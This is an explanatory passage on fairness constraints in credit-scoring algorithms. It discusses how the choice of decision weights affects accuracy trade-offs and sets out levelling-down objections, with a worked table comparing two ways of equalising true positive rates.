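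With the new weights, the best unconstrained rule would accept everyone with a score of 0.4 or more. The proof about binding constraints still holds, so forcing the true positive rates to match would make decisions worse as measured by those weights. But the gap between the rates would be only 9 points instead of 29. An estimate of how much a fairness constraint worsens decisions is therefore meaningful only if the weights are stated with it, and choosing those weights is partly a moral decision.

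### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that developers often achieve parity by making some groups worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The lender can satisfy equal opportunity in two ways:

| Method | Blue accepted | Green accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to more Green applicants | 700 | 568 | 72.3% |
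| Lend to fewer Blue applicants | 400 | 304 | 72.0% |

The second method refuses 300 Blue applicants, 180 of whom would have repaid, and helps almost nobody. It is only slightly less accurate than the first here, and with half as many Blue applicants it would be more accurate. An algorithm that maximises accuracy under equal opportunity would then choose it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues pair each parity measure with the harm it is meant to address and a direct remedy for that harm. In lending, if the harm is that applicants who would repay are refused, a regulator could require a minimum true positive rate for every group. The lender couldn't meet that requirement by refusing more Blue applicants and would have to lend to more Green ones. In the example, most of the extra borrowers would default, leaving them with fees and damaged credit. Whether this counts as levelling up depends on how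 much a loan is worth to someone who may not be able to repay it.

Also requiring calibration can make levelling down harder to avoid. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied how to equalise one error rate, measured with average scores, while keeping scores calibrated. The best method withholds information about randomly chosen people in the better-served group, which makes predictions for that group worse. Even this isn't enough in the loan example, where people who repay have an average score of 0.74 if they are Blue and 0.55 if they are Green. If the lender ignored every Blue record, the average for Blue applicants who repay would still be 0.63, so only better predictions for Green applicants could close the gap.

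*Designing Equitable Algorithms* argues that popular fairness constraints often harm the marginalised groups they are meant to protect and can leave every group worse off. The objection is strong where a decision about one person doesn't limit what others can have, as in medical screening. It is weaker where a programme has a fixed number of places, because giving more places to one group leaves fewer for another, and a rule against making anyone worse off would preserve existing disparities.
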